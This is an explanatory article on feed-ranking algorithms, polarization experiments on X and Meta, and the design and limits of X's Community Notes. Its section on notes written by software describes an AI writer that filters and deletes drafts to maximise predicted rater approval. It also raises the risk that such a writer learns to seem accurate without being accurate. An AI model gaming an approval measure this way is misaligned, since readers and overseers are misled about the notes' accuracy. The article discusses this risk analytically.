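Some support for the reply mechanism came from inside X. 404 Media's *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* (2026) quotes Nikita Bier, X's former head of product, who wrote that the reply predictor had been the biggest reason people saw posts designed to enrage them. Bier added that X multiplied the predictor's weight by 15 for posts by friends in July 2026, and that enraging posts then fell by an "order of magnitude". He gave no data, and X did not answer 404 Media's request for comment. X's August 2026 weights still favoured replies heavily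 over likes.

### Modelling the feedback loop

A loop can also develop when people share only posts they agree with. In the model by Germano and colleagues, described in the previous section, a high weight on shares moves extreme items up a ranking that is the same for all users. *Rewarding Engagement and Personalization in Popularity-Based Rankings Amplifies Extremism and Polarization* (D'Ignazi, Fraxanet and colleagues, 2026) extends that work to personalised rankings and tests it on people.

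In their model, readers and news items each have one of five positions, from −2 (extreme left) to 2 (extreme right). The chance that a reader clicks on an item is proportional to

β^(N − r) × C

where N is the number of items, r is the item's place in the list, and C is the probability that someone with the reader's views would choose an item with that position if rank played no part. With β at 1.2, for example, each step up the list makes a click 20% more likely. After clicking, the reader may also highlight the item, as in the earlier model.

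The platform keeps separate popularity scores for the left, the centre and the right. In the reader's own group's ranking, a click still adds 1 point and a highlight adds another η. In the other two rankings, the platform multiplies both amounts by 1 − λ (lambda), the degree of personalisation being λ. Suppose η is 100 and a right-wing reader clicks on an item and highlights it. If λ is 0, the item gains 101 points in all three rankings. If λ is 0.5, it gains 101 points in the right's ranking and 50.5 in each of the others. If λ is 1, it gains points only in the right's ranking.

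Personalisation matters because people with extreme views highlight more, which the researchers confirmed in a first experiment. With a high η, the most extreme readers in each camp have the most influence over its ranking. With a high λ, clicks from the centre and the other side no longer weaken that influence. A moderate conservative then sees the extreme right's favourites at the top, clicks on some of them because of their position, and so pushes them up further.

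D'Ignazi and colleagues ran 1,000 simulations for each setting, with 250 simulated readers arriving one after another. They measured extremism as the average distance of clicked items from the centre, and polarization as the average position of items clicked by the right minus that of items clicked by the left. If those averages are 1.2 and −1.0, polarization is 2.2. Across a wide range of settings, rewarding highlights and personalising the ranking increased both measures. A second experiment with human readers found the same when it compared a feed that did both with one that did neither, but it could not separate the effects of the two choices. It also measured what people read, which may change without changing what they believe.

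### Seven weeks with the algorithm on or off

In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) looked for changes in belief. In the summer of 2023, they randomly assigned American X users to the algorithmic or the chronological feed and paid them $2.50 to use the assigned feed for about seven weeks and then take a second survey. The results cover 4,965 people who completed both surveys. About 85% said they kept to their assigned feed always or most of the time.

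Before the experiment, 76% of participants used X's default algorithmic feed and 24% used the chronological one. The researchers analyzed these groups separately. Among the 1,206 people who started on the chronological feed, they compared those who switched to the algorithmic feed with those who stayed. Among the 3,759 who started on the algorithmic feed, they compared those who switched to the chronological feed with those who stayed. The effects below are in standard deviations, and an asterisk marks statistically significant ones.

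| Outcome | Algorithm switched on | Algorithm switched off |
|---|---|---|
| Engagement with X | +0.14* | −0.06 |
| Conservative policy priorities | +0.11* | +0.04 |
| Belief that investigating Trump was unacceptable | +0.08* | 0.00 |
| Pro-Kremlin views on the war in Ukraine | +0.12* | +0.01 |
| All views on policy and news | +0.12* | +0.02 |
| Partisanship and affective polarization | 0.00 | 0.00 |

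People who switched to the algorithm were 4.7 percentage points more likely to prioritise issues that Republicans consider important, such as inflation, immigration and crime. They were also 7.4 points less likely to view Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, positively. Overall, the shift in views would move someone from the middle of the comparison group to about the 55th percentile. It seems to have occurred mainly among Republicans and independents, though the sample was too small to be sure.

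Affective polarization did not change in either direction. Milli and colleagues had found that people felt worse about their political opponents just after reading tweets the algorithm had selected. Both results could be true if the feeling soon fades, or if a general question about the parties is not sensitive enough to detect it.

Some participants installed a browser extension that let the researchers see what the algorithm promoted. Conservative posts made up 14.6% of the chronological feed and 17.1% of the algorithmic one, while liberal posts made up 32.0% and 33.0%. The share of posts from news organisations was 26.7% in the chronological feed and 11.3% in the algorithmic one. Posts in the algorithmic feed had nearly five times as many likes on average. Walter Quattrociocchi, a computer scientist at Sapienza University of Rome, said in Science Media Centre Spain's *Study shows X's (Twitter)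 algorithm moves users towards more conservative political positions* (2026) that the algorithm promoted highly engaging political posts, which in this setting happened to be more conservative. The same ranking might therefore push opinion leftward where liberal posts get more engagement. An earlier study had found that Twitter's algorithm favoured right-wing posts well before Elon Musk bought the company. That fits Quattrociocchi's explanation, though it does not rule out that later owners' preferences played a part.

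Gauthier and colleagues attribute the lopsided result to the accounts people follow. Those who switched the algorithm on became more likely to follow conservative activists. Even in their chronological feeds, the share of posts from conservative accounts was then 9 percentage points higher than in the feeds of people who had never switched. People who turned the algorithm off kept following the same accounts, so they still saw posts from accounts the algorithm may have introduced to them months or years earlier.

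The explanation has one serious weakness, which is that the study did not assign people to their original feed. Those who had actively chosen chronological order were slightly older than the rest and more often had a college education. Adjusting for such differences did not change the result, but the survey did not measure how much users like to control what they see, and those who like control may also react more strongly to an algorithm. The comparison between the two groups is therefore less secure than the comparison between staying and switching within each group, which is sound.

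### The 2020 experiments with Meta

The asymmetry might explain why an earlier and larger project found so little. During the 2020 US election, academics worked with Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, to alter the feeds of consenting users. *How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior* (Guess, Malhotra and colleagues, 2023) moved people to a chronological feed. They spent substantially less time on both platforms. They saw more political content and more untrustworthy content, and less uncivil content on Facebook. Over three months, their affective polarization, issue polarization and political knowledge did not change significantly.

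*Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* (Nyhan, Settle and colleagues, 2023) tested whether people become more extreme because they hear mainly from their own side. Facebook estimated the political leaning of the friends, pages and groups of 23,377 users. From September 24 to December 23, it ranked everything from like-minded sources lower for half of these users. The share of such content fell from 53.7% to 36.2%. Content from the other side rose only from 20.7% to 27.9%, and sources with no clear leaning filled most of the remaining gap. Participants became more likely to engage with the like-minded posts they did see. None of the eight main measures of attitudes changed significantly, and the study was large enough to rule out effects of 0.12 standard deviations or more.

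A third experiment removed reshared content and also found no effect on political attitudes, according to the Niskanen Center's interview with Guess, *Are claims that social media polarizes us overblown?*

### Why X and Meta gave different answers

The two sets of results conflict less than headlines about them suggest. Both studies measured affective polarization, and neither found an effect on it. The effects the X study found were on views about current events, such as the Trump investigations and the war in Ukraine, which people may change more easily than their feelings about a party.

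Duration can't explain the contrast, because the Meta experiments lasted longer than the one on X. It may help explain why affective polarization did not change in either case, since both periods were short compared with years of use. *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects*, which tested slanted video recommendations on gun policy and the minimum wage, was also short. But duration alone does not determine the result, since *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (2024) reports that a much more targeted change to X's feed did affect this measure.

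The platforms differ more clearly in how much political content users see. Political posts made up 6.9% of what the median Facebook user saw in the summer of 2020, but about half of the posts in the X feeds that Gauthier and colleagues collected. The two studies classified posts differently, and the X figure comes only from participants who installed the extension. Even so, reordering an X feed probably changes the political content a person reads far more than reordering a Facebook feed does.

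Earlier exposure is the most interesting explanation. The Meta experiments changed the feeds of existing users, so they resemble the half of the X study in which people turned the algorithm off. That half also found no change in political attitudes, even though switching the algorithm on had an effect on the same platform in the same weeks. People who leave a platform lose the accounts they follow as well as the algorithm, and a 2018 experiment found that deactivating Facebook reduced political polarization. But quitting also changes how people spend their time, so that result has other possible causes.

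The persistence of followed accounts fits the chronological experiment better than the one by Nyhan and colleagues. In their study, Facebook pushed down posts from users' existing like-minded friends, pages and groups. Users saw about a third less of that content, yet their attitudes stayed the same. For earlier exposure to explain this result, it must have had a lasting effect on people's opinions as well as on their lists of accounts. Nyhan and colleagues found no difference by how long people had been on Facebook, which is slight evidence against this explanation. They recommend longer experiments and experiments with new users, whose opinions and lists of accounts the algorithm has not yet shaped.

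## How Community Notes finds agreement across a divide

X's Community Notes system displays short explanations beneath posts that users consider misleading. It selects notes that people on both sides of a divide approve of, whereas X's feed selects posts for engagement. Community Notes is the best-known working example of bridging.

Community Notes makes a yes-or-no decision about each note and does not rank the main feed. A note might still move a post down the feed indirectly, if fewer people like or share the post after reading the note.

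### From proposal to display

Any user can request a note on a post, but only contributors can write or rate one. To become a contributor, a person must have used X for at least six months and have a verified phone number and a clean record, according to *From Birdwatch to Community Notes* (2026). New contributors begin by rating other people's notes and can write their own once enough of their ratings have matched those notes' eventual status.

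At first only contributors can see a new note. They rate it "helpful", "somewhat helpful" or "not helpful" and tick reasons, such as unreliable sources or argumentative language. The software converts the ratings to 1, 0.5 and 0 and gives the note one of three statuses. Notes marked "Currently Rated Helpful" appear under the post for everyone. Others are marked "Currently Rated Not Helpful", but most stay at "Needs More Ratings". *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (Miller, Baxter and colleagues, 2026) reports that a note needs about ten ratings in practice before it can appear. The software recalculates the status as ratings arrive, so a displayed note can later disappear.

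Once a note appears, X notifies people who had already engaged with the post. X can also attach a note about a photo or video to every other post that uses it. *The Making of Community Notes* (2024), by Baxter, Coleman and colleagues, who built the system, says that X staff had no button to promote or demote a single note. The builders said the company would act against a note only if it broke the platform's rules. If the system produced bad notes, they said, they would rather switch the whole system off and fix it than override individual notes.

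### The pilot and its 84% rule

Twitter launched the pilot in January 2021 under the name Birdwatch, with 500 contributors on the first day. Readers had to visit a separate site to see the notes. A note counted as helpful if at least 84% of its raters said so.

Under this rule, a group that turned up in large numbers could get its own notes through, because contributors tended to approve notes by people on their own side and reject notes by opponents. Twitter also published the code and the ratings, which let anyone work out how many votes a note needed. The team tried several replacements, including variants of PageRank, the algorithm Google uses to weight search results. They ruled out likes and other engagement because they wanted the system to run entirely on public data. The bridging algorithm did best in their tests, and Twitter switched to it on 28 February 2022. Notes became visible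 to everyone in the United States that October and worldwide in December.

The team had planned to show contributors' names on notes, expecting readers to trust a named author more. Contributors did not want their names attached to a correction of the president, so Twitter made contributors anonymous. Readers then had to judge a note by its content and sources.

### Four terms and a threshold

Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues (2022), in *Birdwatch*, set out the method. It is a form of matrix factorization, which explains a table of ratings by a few hidden numbers for each rater and each item. The table here has a row for every rater and a column for every note, and almost all of its cells are empty. In the pilot, the median note had four ratings. The model predicts each rating as

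predicted rating = μ + iᵤ + iₙ + fᵤ × fₙ

- μ is the global mean, which reflects how readily raters in general call notes helpful.
- iᵤ is the rater intercept. It is high for a lenient rater and low for a strict one.
- fᵤ and fₙ are the rater factor and the note factor, which place the rater and the note on a single line. If both are on the same side of zero, their product is positive and the predicted rating goes up. If they are on opposite sides, it goes down.
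- iₙ is the note intercept, the part of the note's helpfulness that the other terms do not explain.

X displays a note if its intercept is at least 0.40. The note becomes "Not Helpful" if its intercept is −0.08 or lower.

The software places raters along a line using only their ratings, with no information about who is left-wing or right-wing. If two people keep giving opposite ratings to the same notes, the fitting process moves them toward opposite ends because that improves the model's predictions. *Two Fault Lines* (2026) calls the two sides "camps". They often correspond to political parties, but the line represents whatever disagreement best accounts for the ratings. X uses only one line because extra ones might fit noise instead of real differences. In the pilot data, adding a second reduced the typical prediction error only from 0.076 to 0.073. One line may be too few for a dispute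 that divides people in some other way, such as one between doctors and everyone else.

To fit the model, the software adjusts all these numbers in small steps until it has made the following total as small as it can:

sum of (actual rating − predicted rating)² + 0.15 × (sum of squared intercepts) + 0.03 × (sum of squared factors)

The first part measures the errors. The other two penalize large numbers, which keeps the model from drawing strong conclusions from a few ratings. According to *Needs More Ratings* (2026), X now refits the model every hour for about 3 million notes and 1.5 million raters. Each note and each rater has an intercept and a factor, so the model has about 9 million numbers to fit.

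### Why intercepts carry the heavier penalty

The system favors agreement between camps because it penalizes intercepts five times as heavily as factors. Suppose the global mean is 0.1 and ten raters, all at +1 on the line and neither lenient nor strict, rate a note helpful. To predict their ratings of 1, the model has to add 0.9 to the mean. It can raise the note's intercept or its factor, and for raters at +1 both have the same effect. The combination with the smallest total penalty puts five times as much on the factor, so the factor is 0.75 and the intercept is 0.15, which leaves the note hidden. With equal penalties, each would be 0.45, and the note would appear with support from only one side.

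Now suppose five of the ten raters are at +1 and five are at −1, and all of them rate the note helpful. Raising the factor would improve the predictions for one half and worsen them for the other. The factor therefore stays at zero, and the intercept has to account for the full 0.9.

This arithmetic assumes that the model matches the ratings exactly. In practice the penalty also holds down the intercepts of notes with few ratings. *Needs More Ratings* calculates that it works as though every note started with about nine extra ratings of zero. A note whose intercept would eventually settle at 0.9 therefore gets about

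0.9 × 5 ÷ (5 + 9) = 0.32 after five ratings

0.9 × 10 ÷ (10 + 9) = 0.47 after ten

The note crosses the threshold at its eighth rating, while a note that would settle at 0.6 needs 18 ratings. Of 529,847 undisplayed notes that had passed the main model's other checks, about a third would have appeared with more ratings of the same quality. Wojcik and colleagues chose this caution because they thought displaying a bad note did more damage than missing a good one.

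### Two notes and ten raters

This example, with invented numbers, compares the bridging rule with a simple average. The global mean is again 0.1 and the rater intercepts are 0. Nine raters are at +1 and one is at −1.

| | Note A | Note B |
|---|---|---|
| Note intercept | 0.45 | 0.10 |
| Note factor | 0 | 0.6 |
| Predicted rating from each rater at +1 | 0.55 | 0.80 |
| Predicted rating from the rater at −1 | 0.55 | −0.40 |
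| Average predicted rating | 0.55 | 0.68 |

For a rater at +1, the prediction for note B is 0.1 + 0.10 + 0.6 = 0.80. For the rater at −1, it is 0.1 + 0.10 − 0.6 = −0.40, which is below the lowest possible rating because the formula doesn't limit predictions to between 0 and 1. The average prediction across the ten raters is (9 × 0.80 − 0.40) ÷ 10 = 0.68.

A system that averaged ratings would rank B above A. The pilot's rule would probably have displayed B, since nine approvals out of ten is more than 84%. Under the bridging rule, X displays A, whose intercept of 0.45 is above the threshold, but not B, whose intercept is 0.10.

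B has the higher average only because so many of the raters were its supporters. With five raters on each side, its average would fall to 0.20, while A's would still be 0.55. B scores higher only if more than about 79% of the raters are from its own side. The intercept removes this advantage because it measures how far above the global mean a note would score if the raters were evenly divided.

### Checks around the model

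X runs the model more than once. The first run gives each note a provisional status, which the software then uses to judge the raters. According to X's *contributor scores* page, a person's ratings count in the second run only if at least 66% of their qualifying ratings matched the provisional statuses. In the pilot, the checks on raters and authors removed about half of all raters and ratings. These checks make it harder for careless or malicious people to influence the result, but they can also exclude someone who often disagrees with the outcome for good reasons.

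The version that X (2025) documented in March 2025 had several additional safeguards:

- If raters tag a note "incorrect" and the model would not have expected those particular raters to do so, the note faces a higher threshold. A strong enough signal blocks it altogether.
- A note becomes "Not Helpful" if both camps clearly reject it, with at least three raters from each.
- Separate models handle countries where Community Notes is new and some individual topics.
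- Every note waits at least 30 minutes before it appears. If another model predicts that the note will soon lose its status, the wait can last up to 180 minutes.

The model behind the longer wait can only delay a note, because matrix factorization always decides the final status. The waits reduce the number of notes that appear briefly and then vanish, but they give false posts more time to spread. X announced a pilot of a new scoring method in November 2025, after criticism that notes appeared too slowly (*Community Notes Public Comments to the Oversight Board*, 2025).

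*Hyperactive Minority Alter the Stability of Community Notes* (2026) found that a small minority of contributors submitted a disproportionate share of the ratings between 2021 and 2025. These contributors were selective about what they rated and much more polarized than contributors as a whole. The factors can correct for one camp's greater numbers, but they can't supply the opinions of people who rarely rate anything.

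### Notes written by software

Since September 2025, X has let outside programs propose notes, though people still rate them. R Street's *AI Writers on Community Notes* (2026) counted 31,464 AI-written notes in the first seven months, or 7.4% of the total. X displayed 18.0% of these, compared with 8.9% of notes written by people.

The share of notes written by AI has grown quickly. In June 2026, one AI writer, X's own Community Writer, produced 41% of proposed notes and 52% of displayed ones, according to Miller and colleagues, who work on the system at X. DiResta (2026) points out in *I Built an AI Bot to Fact-Check the Midterms* that X runs all six of the AI writers that dominate the programme. Raters still decide which notes are displayed.

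The Community Writer also puts new optimization pressure on the measure. For each post, it drafts several notes, picks the one that a model predicts raters will like best, and discards drafts that seem unlikely to succeed. After submitting a note, it monitors the ratings and deletes the note if it seems likely to fail. X rewards this kind of selection in all AI writers by tying their daily quota to their hit rate, which is the share of their notes rated helpful minus the share rated not helpful. A hit rate of 10% allows 50 notes a day, and 20% allows 500. Human writers have a hit rate of about 1.4%.

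A program trained to write notes that raters approve of will learn to write accurate ones if raters check sources carefully, but if they often judge by tone, it will learn to sound neutral and well sourced. Approval rates could be high in either case, so Goodhart's law is a reason to check the notes' accuracy separately.

### Testing the notes on Twitter users

The best evidence that bridging selects better notes comes from surveys that Twitter ran before the full launch. Wojcik and colleagues showed randomly chosen users a potentially misleading tweet, with or without a note, and asked whether they agreed with the tweet's main claim. Another group rated how helpful the note was.

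The December 2021 survey, with 7,387 respondents, compared ways of choosing notes. Notes that passed the 84% rule made people 22% less likely to agree with the misleading tweet, while notes chosen by matrix factorization made them 41% less likely. Democrats found the matrix factorization notes about three percentage points more helpful than the alternatives, and Republicans found them about ten points more helpful.

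The 41% is probably too high. Twitter used this survey to choose its algorithm, and the algorithm that scores best in a survey tends to do so partly by luck. The survey also included only 38 notes. In April 2022 the researchers tested the chosen algorithm with 15,935 new respondents and 46 new notes, and the notes reduced agreement with the tweets by 26%. If 40 in 100 people would have agreed with a tweet on its own, about 30 would agree after seeing the note. Some of the April notes had scored too low for display, which may have made the result look weaker. The researchers did not repeat the comparison with the 84% rule, so the size of bridging's advantage remains uncertain.

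The notes had similar effects on Democrats and Republicans, but nearly 80% of Democrats found the algorithm's choices helpful, compared with close to half of Republicans. At least 70% of each party called them helpful or neutral. For comparison, a 2019 Pew survey found that about 70% of Republicans thought fact-checkers favoured one side.

The notes made people less likely to agree with a tweet's claim, but had no significant effect on whether they called the tweet accurate, so a survey that asked only about accuracy would have missed this effect. Wojcik and colleagues suspect that some people accept that a specific claim is false but still feel that the tweet conveys a larger truth.

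### Sharing, deletion and trust

In August and September 2022, Twitter showed notes to some randomly chosen users and hid them from others during normal use. Those who could see a note were 25–34% less likely to like or retweet the post it was attached to. Random assignment makes this strong evidence about individual readers. The true effect may be larger, because data delays caused Twitter to misclassify a few users.

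Researchers have since studied whole posts. Slaughter and colleagues, cited by Miller and colleagues, found that reposts fell by 46% after a note appeared. Chuai and colleagues estimated that notes reduced the spread of misleading posts by 62% on average and raised the odds that authors would delete them by 103%. An increase of that size in the odds would raise a 10% probability of deletion to about 18%.

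A percentage drop in sharing after a note appears also corresponds to a smaller percentage drop in the post's total spread. If a post gets 70% of its reposts before its note appears, a 46% cut in the rest reduces the total by only about 14%. These studies also lack the A/B test's random assignment. Posts with notes differ from posts without them, and people who delete a post may be responding to angry replies as well as to the note.

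Readers seem to prefer notes to the warning labels that platforms used before. Drolsbach and colleagues found that people trusted fact-checks more when a note gave context about the particular post than when a generic flag marked the post as misinformation. This advantage may come more from the explanation than from the bridging rule, since a professional fact-checker could write the same few sentences.

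### Notes and professional fact-checkers

The builders argue that the rule produces accurate notes because people who normally disagree tend to approve the same note only when it is right. Allen and colleagues found that 97% of the notes they examined about COVID-19 vaccines were entirely accurate, which is encouraging but narrow evidence. The result may not carry over to subjects where both camps share a mistaken belief, since the formula has no term for accuracy. Wojcik and colleagues acknowledged that the system does not guarantee any minimum standard of accuracy.

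Researchers disagree about whether crowds check claims faster than experts. *Community Moderation and the New Epistemology of Fact Checking on Social Media* (Augenstein, Bakker and colleagues, 2025) cites one study in which 20 to 30 ordinary people of varied politics reached accurate verdicts faster than experts. In another study, the crowd was faster in less than 6% of cases. Baxter and colleagues said that in the first days of the Israel–Hamas war, notes took a median of about five hours, while fact-checkers published some of the same corrections two to four days later. Baxter and colleagues built the system, and their comparison concerns old footage and video game clips, which are quick to identify.

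Crowds can check more claims than professional fact-checkers, who had only 439 independent projects worldwide in May 2024, far too few to examine every popular claim. Professionals are better placed to check claims that require specialist knowledge or a call to a witness, and note writers often depend on their work. Borenstein and colleagues found that notes about already documented falsehoods were twice as likely to cite fact-checkers as other sources. Augenstein and colleagues therefore argue against choosing between the two systems. In 2025, Meta replaced its fact-checking partnerships in the United States with notes. Meta's *Community Notes PAO Request* (2025) says that the company first built its system on X's algorithm.

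Bouchaud and Ramaciotti (2026) argue in *Community Notes undermoderate polarizing content by design creating risks in electoral processes* that requiring agreement from both camps also keeps coverage low on the most polarizing subjects.

### Did the new rule change the raters?

A ranking objective can also change how people behave, as Facebook's did in 2018. *Algorithmic Intervention Decreases Polarization in Content Moderation* (Bertani, Mohammadi and Yasseri, 2026) looked for such a change among Community Notes contributors by comparing the eight months before the switch from the 84% rule, which it calls majority rule, with the seven months after. The data covered 8,805 notes and 4,367 contributors. The contributor total is the sum of 2,196 raters before the switch and 2,171 after it, so anyone active in both periods is counted twice.

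The researchers built a network of contributors for each period. They linked two people if one had consistently rated the other's notes as helpful (a positive link) or not helpful (a negative one). They then calculated each network's modularity, antagonism and alignment. Modularity is high when contributors form separate clusters, with positive links mostly inside them. Antagonism is the share of links that are negative. Alignment measures how neatly the contributors divide into two opposing camps, on a scale from 0 (no better than chance) to 1 (a perfect division).

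| | Before the switch | After the switch |
|---|---|---|
| Modularity | 0.85 | 0.56 |
| Antagonism | 0.32 | 0.39 |
| Alignment | 0.740 | 0.649 |

Contributors became harsher towards each other, but their hostility was less closely tied to the divide between camps. The model's estimates of people's positions also clustered less at the two extremes.

Bertani and colleagues suggest that the harshness may come from the way new contributors earn the right to write notes. They must first rate notes in line with the eventual consensus, and "not helpful" is often the easier rating to give because a rater can point to an obvious flaw, whereas justifying "helpful" would require checking the sources. If this is correct, a rule meant to train careful raters also encouraged them to look for faults.

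The researchers say their design cannot show that the algorithm caused the changes. It compares contributors before and after one date, so anything else that changed around then could have produced the same result. For example, Russia invaded Ukraine four days before the switch, which gave contributors a new subject that did not divide Americans in the usual way. The number of people submitting ratings also doubled, from 6,155 to 12,813, though filtering removed most of them.

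Newcomers do not seem to explain the result. When the researchers limited the second network to people who had been there in the first period, alignment fell further, to 0.620, and antagonism rose to 0.446. But this check can't rule out the effect of new topics, because the same people were rating different notes. Polarization also declined gradually over several months. Contributors might have been adapting slowly to the new rule, since a banner had told them that majority rule no longer applied, but a slow change in the news or in the crowd would look the same. A stronger test would have introduced the rule in some places before others and compared them over the same months. The pilot's contributors were all in one country, so Twitter had no obvious comparison group.

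Bertani and colleagues also tested whether the notes had improved. They picked 80 notes at random from each period and had ten outside evaluators judge each one. About 64% of judgements of the later notes were favourable, compared with 58% for the earlier ones, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.155). In their discussion, they nonetheless associate the switch with more helpful notes, which is more than this result supports.

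The researchers also chose notes without regard to status, so the test compared the notes people wrote rather than the notes each rule would have displayed. Bridging could select better notes for display even if it did not improve the average proposed note. To test that, evaluators would have to compare the notes each rule would have selected from the same pool, as Twitter's respondents did in December 2021.

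## What Community Notes leaves without a note

Most of the notes people write for X never appear under a post. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti analysed all 1.9 million notes X had made public by March 2025, along with 135 million ratings from 1.15 million contributors. About 73% of the notes flagged a post as misleading, and X displays only notes of that kind. Of these, 11.97% gained enough support to appear. Contributors clearly rejected 2.8%, and they never reached a verdict on the remaining 85%.

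Those figures cover only posts for which somebody wrote a note. Users asked for notes on 1.9 million posts, and contributors proposed one for 12.5% of them. Four in five of the posts had a request from just one user, so many may not have needed a note. But even among posts with requests from at least five users, only 17.1% got a visible note.

The notes that do appear often come late. Between January and March 2025, the median delay was 4 hours 47 minutes from a note's submission and 15 hours 17 minutes from the original post, so much of the delay came before the note was submitted. *Auditing the Auditors* (Alimohammadi, Huang and colleagues, 2026) cites research showing that a note attached within 12 hours cut a post's reposts by about 50%, while one attached after about 48 hours cut them by less than 10%.

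### Elections and scams

Bouchaud and Ramaciotti used keywords to pick out notes about four elections. They compared these with all notes from the same country in the same period, from a month before each vote to a week after it.

| Election | Election notes displayed | All notes displayed |
|---|---|---|
| United States, 2024 | 6.9% | 14.7% |
| United Kingdom, 2024 | 8.2% | 10.9% |
| France, 2024 | 12.8% | 16.8% |
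| Germany, 2025 | 8.6% | 11.9% |

The right-hand column includes the election notes, so the gap between election notes and everything else is somewhat wider than the table shows. Notes about scams, fraud and impersonation were displayed far more often, at 39%. *Two Fault Lines*, which uses data up to June 2026 and its own keywords, gives a similar ordering: 27.2% for scams and fraud, 7.4% for elections, 6.7% for immigration and 6.3% for Israel and Gaza.

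Posts by prominent political accounts seldom get a visible note. Among posts for which contributors had proposed notes, a note appeared on 3% of Elon Musk's and less than 0.1% of those from Kamala Harris's campaign. Parody and entertainment accounts had much higher rates.

### Does the shortfall follow from the rule?

Bouchaud and Ramaciotti argue that Community Notes leaves divisive false claims without a note. X displays a note only if its intercept, the part of its helpfulness that raters' viewpoints do not explain, reaches 0.40. If a false claim divides people, those who believe it will reject even a well-sourced correction, and the note's intercept will stay low.

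A small calculation with invented numbers supports them for claims that divide people completely. Suppose the global mean is 0.1 and the raters come equally from both camps. One camp rates an accurate correction 1 and the other rates it 0, so the average is 0.5. The intercept then climbs towards 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.4 as ratings accumulate, but the model's penalty, which works like nine extra ratings of zero, keeps it from arriving. After 100 ratings it stands at

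0.4 × 100 ÷ (100 + 9) = 0.37

and no number of further ratings will get the note displayed. But if a fifth of the hostile camp approves, the average is 0.6, the intercept heads for 0.5, and the note crosses the threshold at its 36th rating. So the rule blocks a correction that one camp rejects outright, and merely delays one that wins over a minority of that camp. The correction's accuracy makes no difference to the calculation except through the ratings.

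The argument also needs the model's camps to match real political divisions, and there is good evidence that they do. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti estimated the politics of X users from the members of parliament they followed, then compared the results with the model's line in 13 countries. In the United States, 95.0% of notes on posts by Republican members of Congress fell on one side of the line, and 94.6% of notes on Democrats' posts fell on the other. Across all 13 countries, given a random note from each side, one could tell which was which from the politics of the posts' authors about 81% of the time, compared with 50% by guessing.

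Low display rates alone don't show that X is withholding good corrections, because partisans may write worse notes during elections. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti compared how often notes appeared but didn't establish how many of the hidden ones were accurate. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, assessed accuracy in 2024 and found that 74% of accurate notes on election misinformation had failed to gain enough agreement, according to Stewart, Greenwold and Marselo (2025), in *Community Notes*.

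Some evidence also suggests that how a note is written affects whether it is displayed. R Street found that X displayed 15.8% of AI-written political notes but only 5.7% of human ones. The comparison is rough because the AI programs and the humans were working on different posts, but a rule that made agreement on politics impossible would have blocked both kinds of note. *Needs More Ratings* found that some notes also fail because too few people rate them. The design argument probably explains part of the election gap, but nobody has measured how much.

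### What withholding might protect

The best reply to Bouchaud and Ramaciotti is that the rule protects trust. People may accept notes because they have never seen one that looked like an attack by the other side. If X showed notes that half its users consider partisan, those users might ignore all notes, including the ones about scams and fake photographs. Mark Zuckerberg made a related complaint when Meta dropped its American fact-checkers in January 2025, saying they had "destroyed more trust than they've created".

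Bouchaud and Ramaciotti acknowledge that readers seem to trust displayed notes more than expert warnings. But that may be because the notes include explanations, not because of the rule that selects them, so readers might not trust notes less if X also displayed some contested ones.

Withholding a note may also mislead people. Pennycook and colleagues, cited in *Two Fault Lines*, found that putting warnings on some false headlines made the unmarked ones look more accurate. They called this the implied truth effect. If readers respond to notes the same way, a false election claim without a note could seem more credible because other posts have notes.

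An experiment could settle much of this. Professional fact-checkers would first grade a large sample of hidden notes, which would show how many accurate corrections the rule withholds. X would then display the accurate but contested ones to a random half of users for several months. Twitter ran a similar test in 2022, but with notes that had already passed the rule.

The main outcome would be how people later respond to uncontested notes. If users whose side the contested notes had contradicted began to disbelieve notes about scams, or raters from that side stopped taking part, withholding contested notes would have a real benefit to weigh against its harm. If trust held steady and fewer people believed the election falsehoods, the argument that withholding protects trust would fail. A short survey would not be enough to test this argument, because a reputation takes time to lose.

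### A second line of disagreement

X's model uses a single line, which is a problem if people disagree in more than one way. In *Two Fault Lines*, Andreou and Sirivianos refitted the model with a second line, using 213 million ratings of 2.3 million notes.

Adding lines to a model always makes it fit its own data better, so they tested it on ratings they had held back. The typical error, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.309 with one line, 0.290 with two and 0.289 with three. When they shuffled the ratings at random, two lines predicted no better than none. The second line therefore captures a real pattern in the ratings, and a third adds almost nothing. Twitter's researchers had found little use for a second line in the much smaller pilot data.

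They then checked whether the extra line merely reflected the subject of the notes. They removed all notes about COVID-19 and Ukraine, estimated raters' positions from notes on eight other subjects, and used those positions to predict ratings on the two they had removed. Raters' positions on the extra line improved the predictions for both subjects more than their positions on the first line did. The extra line seems to reflect a viewpoint people carry from one subject to another.

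Andreou and Sirivianos interpret the line as trust in institutions such as health agencies and mainstream news outlets. This is a reasonable guess from the subjects at its far end, but they did not measure anyone's trust directly, and part of the line may reflect region or language.

If they are right, a left-wing and a right-wing voter who both trust the health authorities might approve a note on vaccines, while sceptics in both parties reject it. The note would then fail even though it bridges the political divide. To see how often this happens, the researchers took notes that had at least 100 ratings and barely divided people politically, then sorted them into fifths by their distance from the middle of the second line. X had displayed 71.5% of the notes in the fifth nearest the middle and 11.7% of those in the fifth furthest out.

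A two-line model would not by itself get these notes displayed. Their intercepts were low in both versions, so X would hide them under its present threshold either way. The second line shows only that they score badly because people at one end of it like them and others do not. X would still have to decide whether to require agreement across both divides, which would hide more notes, or accept agreement across either, which would display more. Andreou and Sirivianos leave that choice open.

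### Languages with too few raters

Other notes are not displayed because hardly any contributors read the language they are written in. Stewart and colleagues sorted 671,358 notes from September 2024 to June 2025 by language and found 79 languages. English made up 62% of the notes, and the top five languages more than 90%. Of the 48 languages with fewer than 100 notes each, 42 had no displayed notes. Hindi had only 391 notes, although India is among the countries that post most on X. The count of 79 is approximate because the software that identified the languages was least reliable for the rarest ones.

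*Two Fault Lines* reports that X displayed 7.8% of notes in Greek script, compared with 10.9% of all notes. But the median Greek note had 19 ratings, compared with 37 for the median note overall. When the researchers adjusted for this difference, the Greek rate rose to 11.7%. Among the ten language groups they examined, only Hindi stayed below the overall rate after adjustment, at 9.3%.

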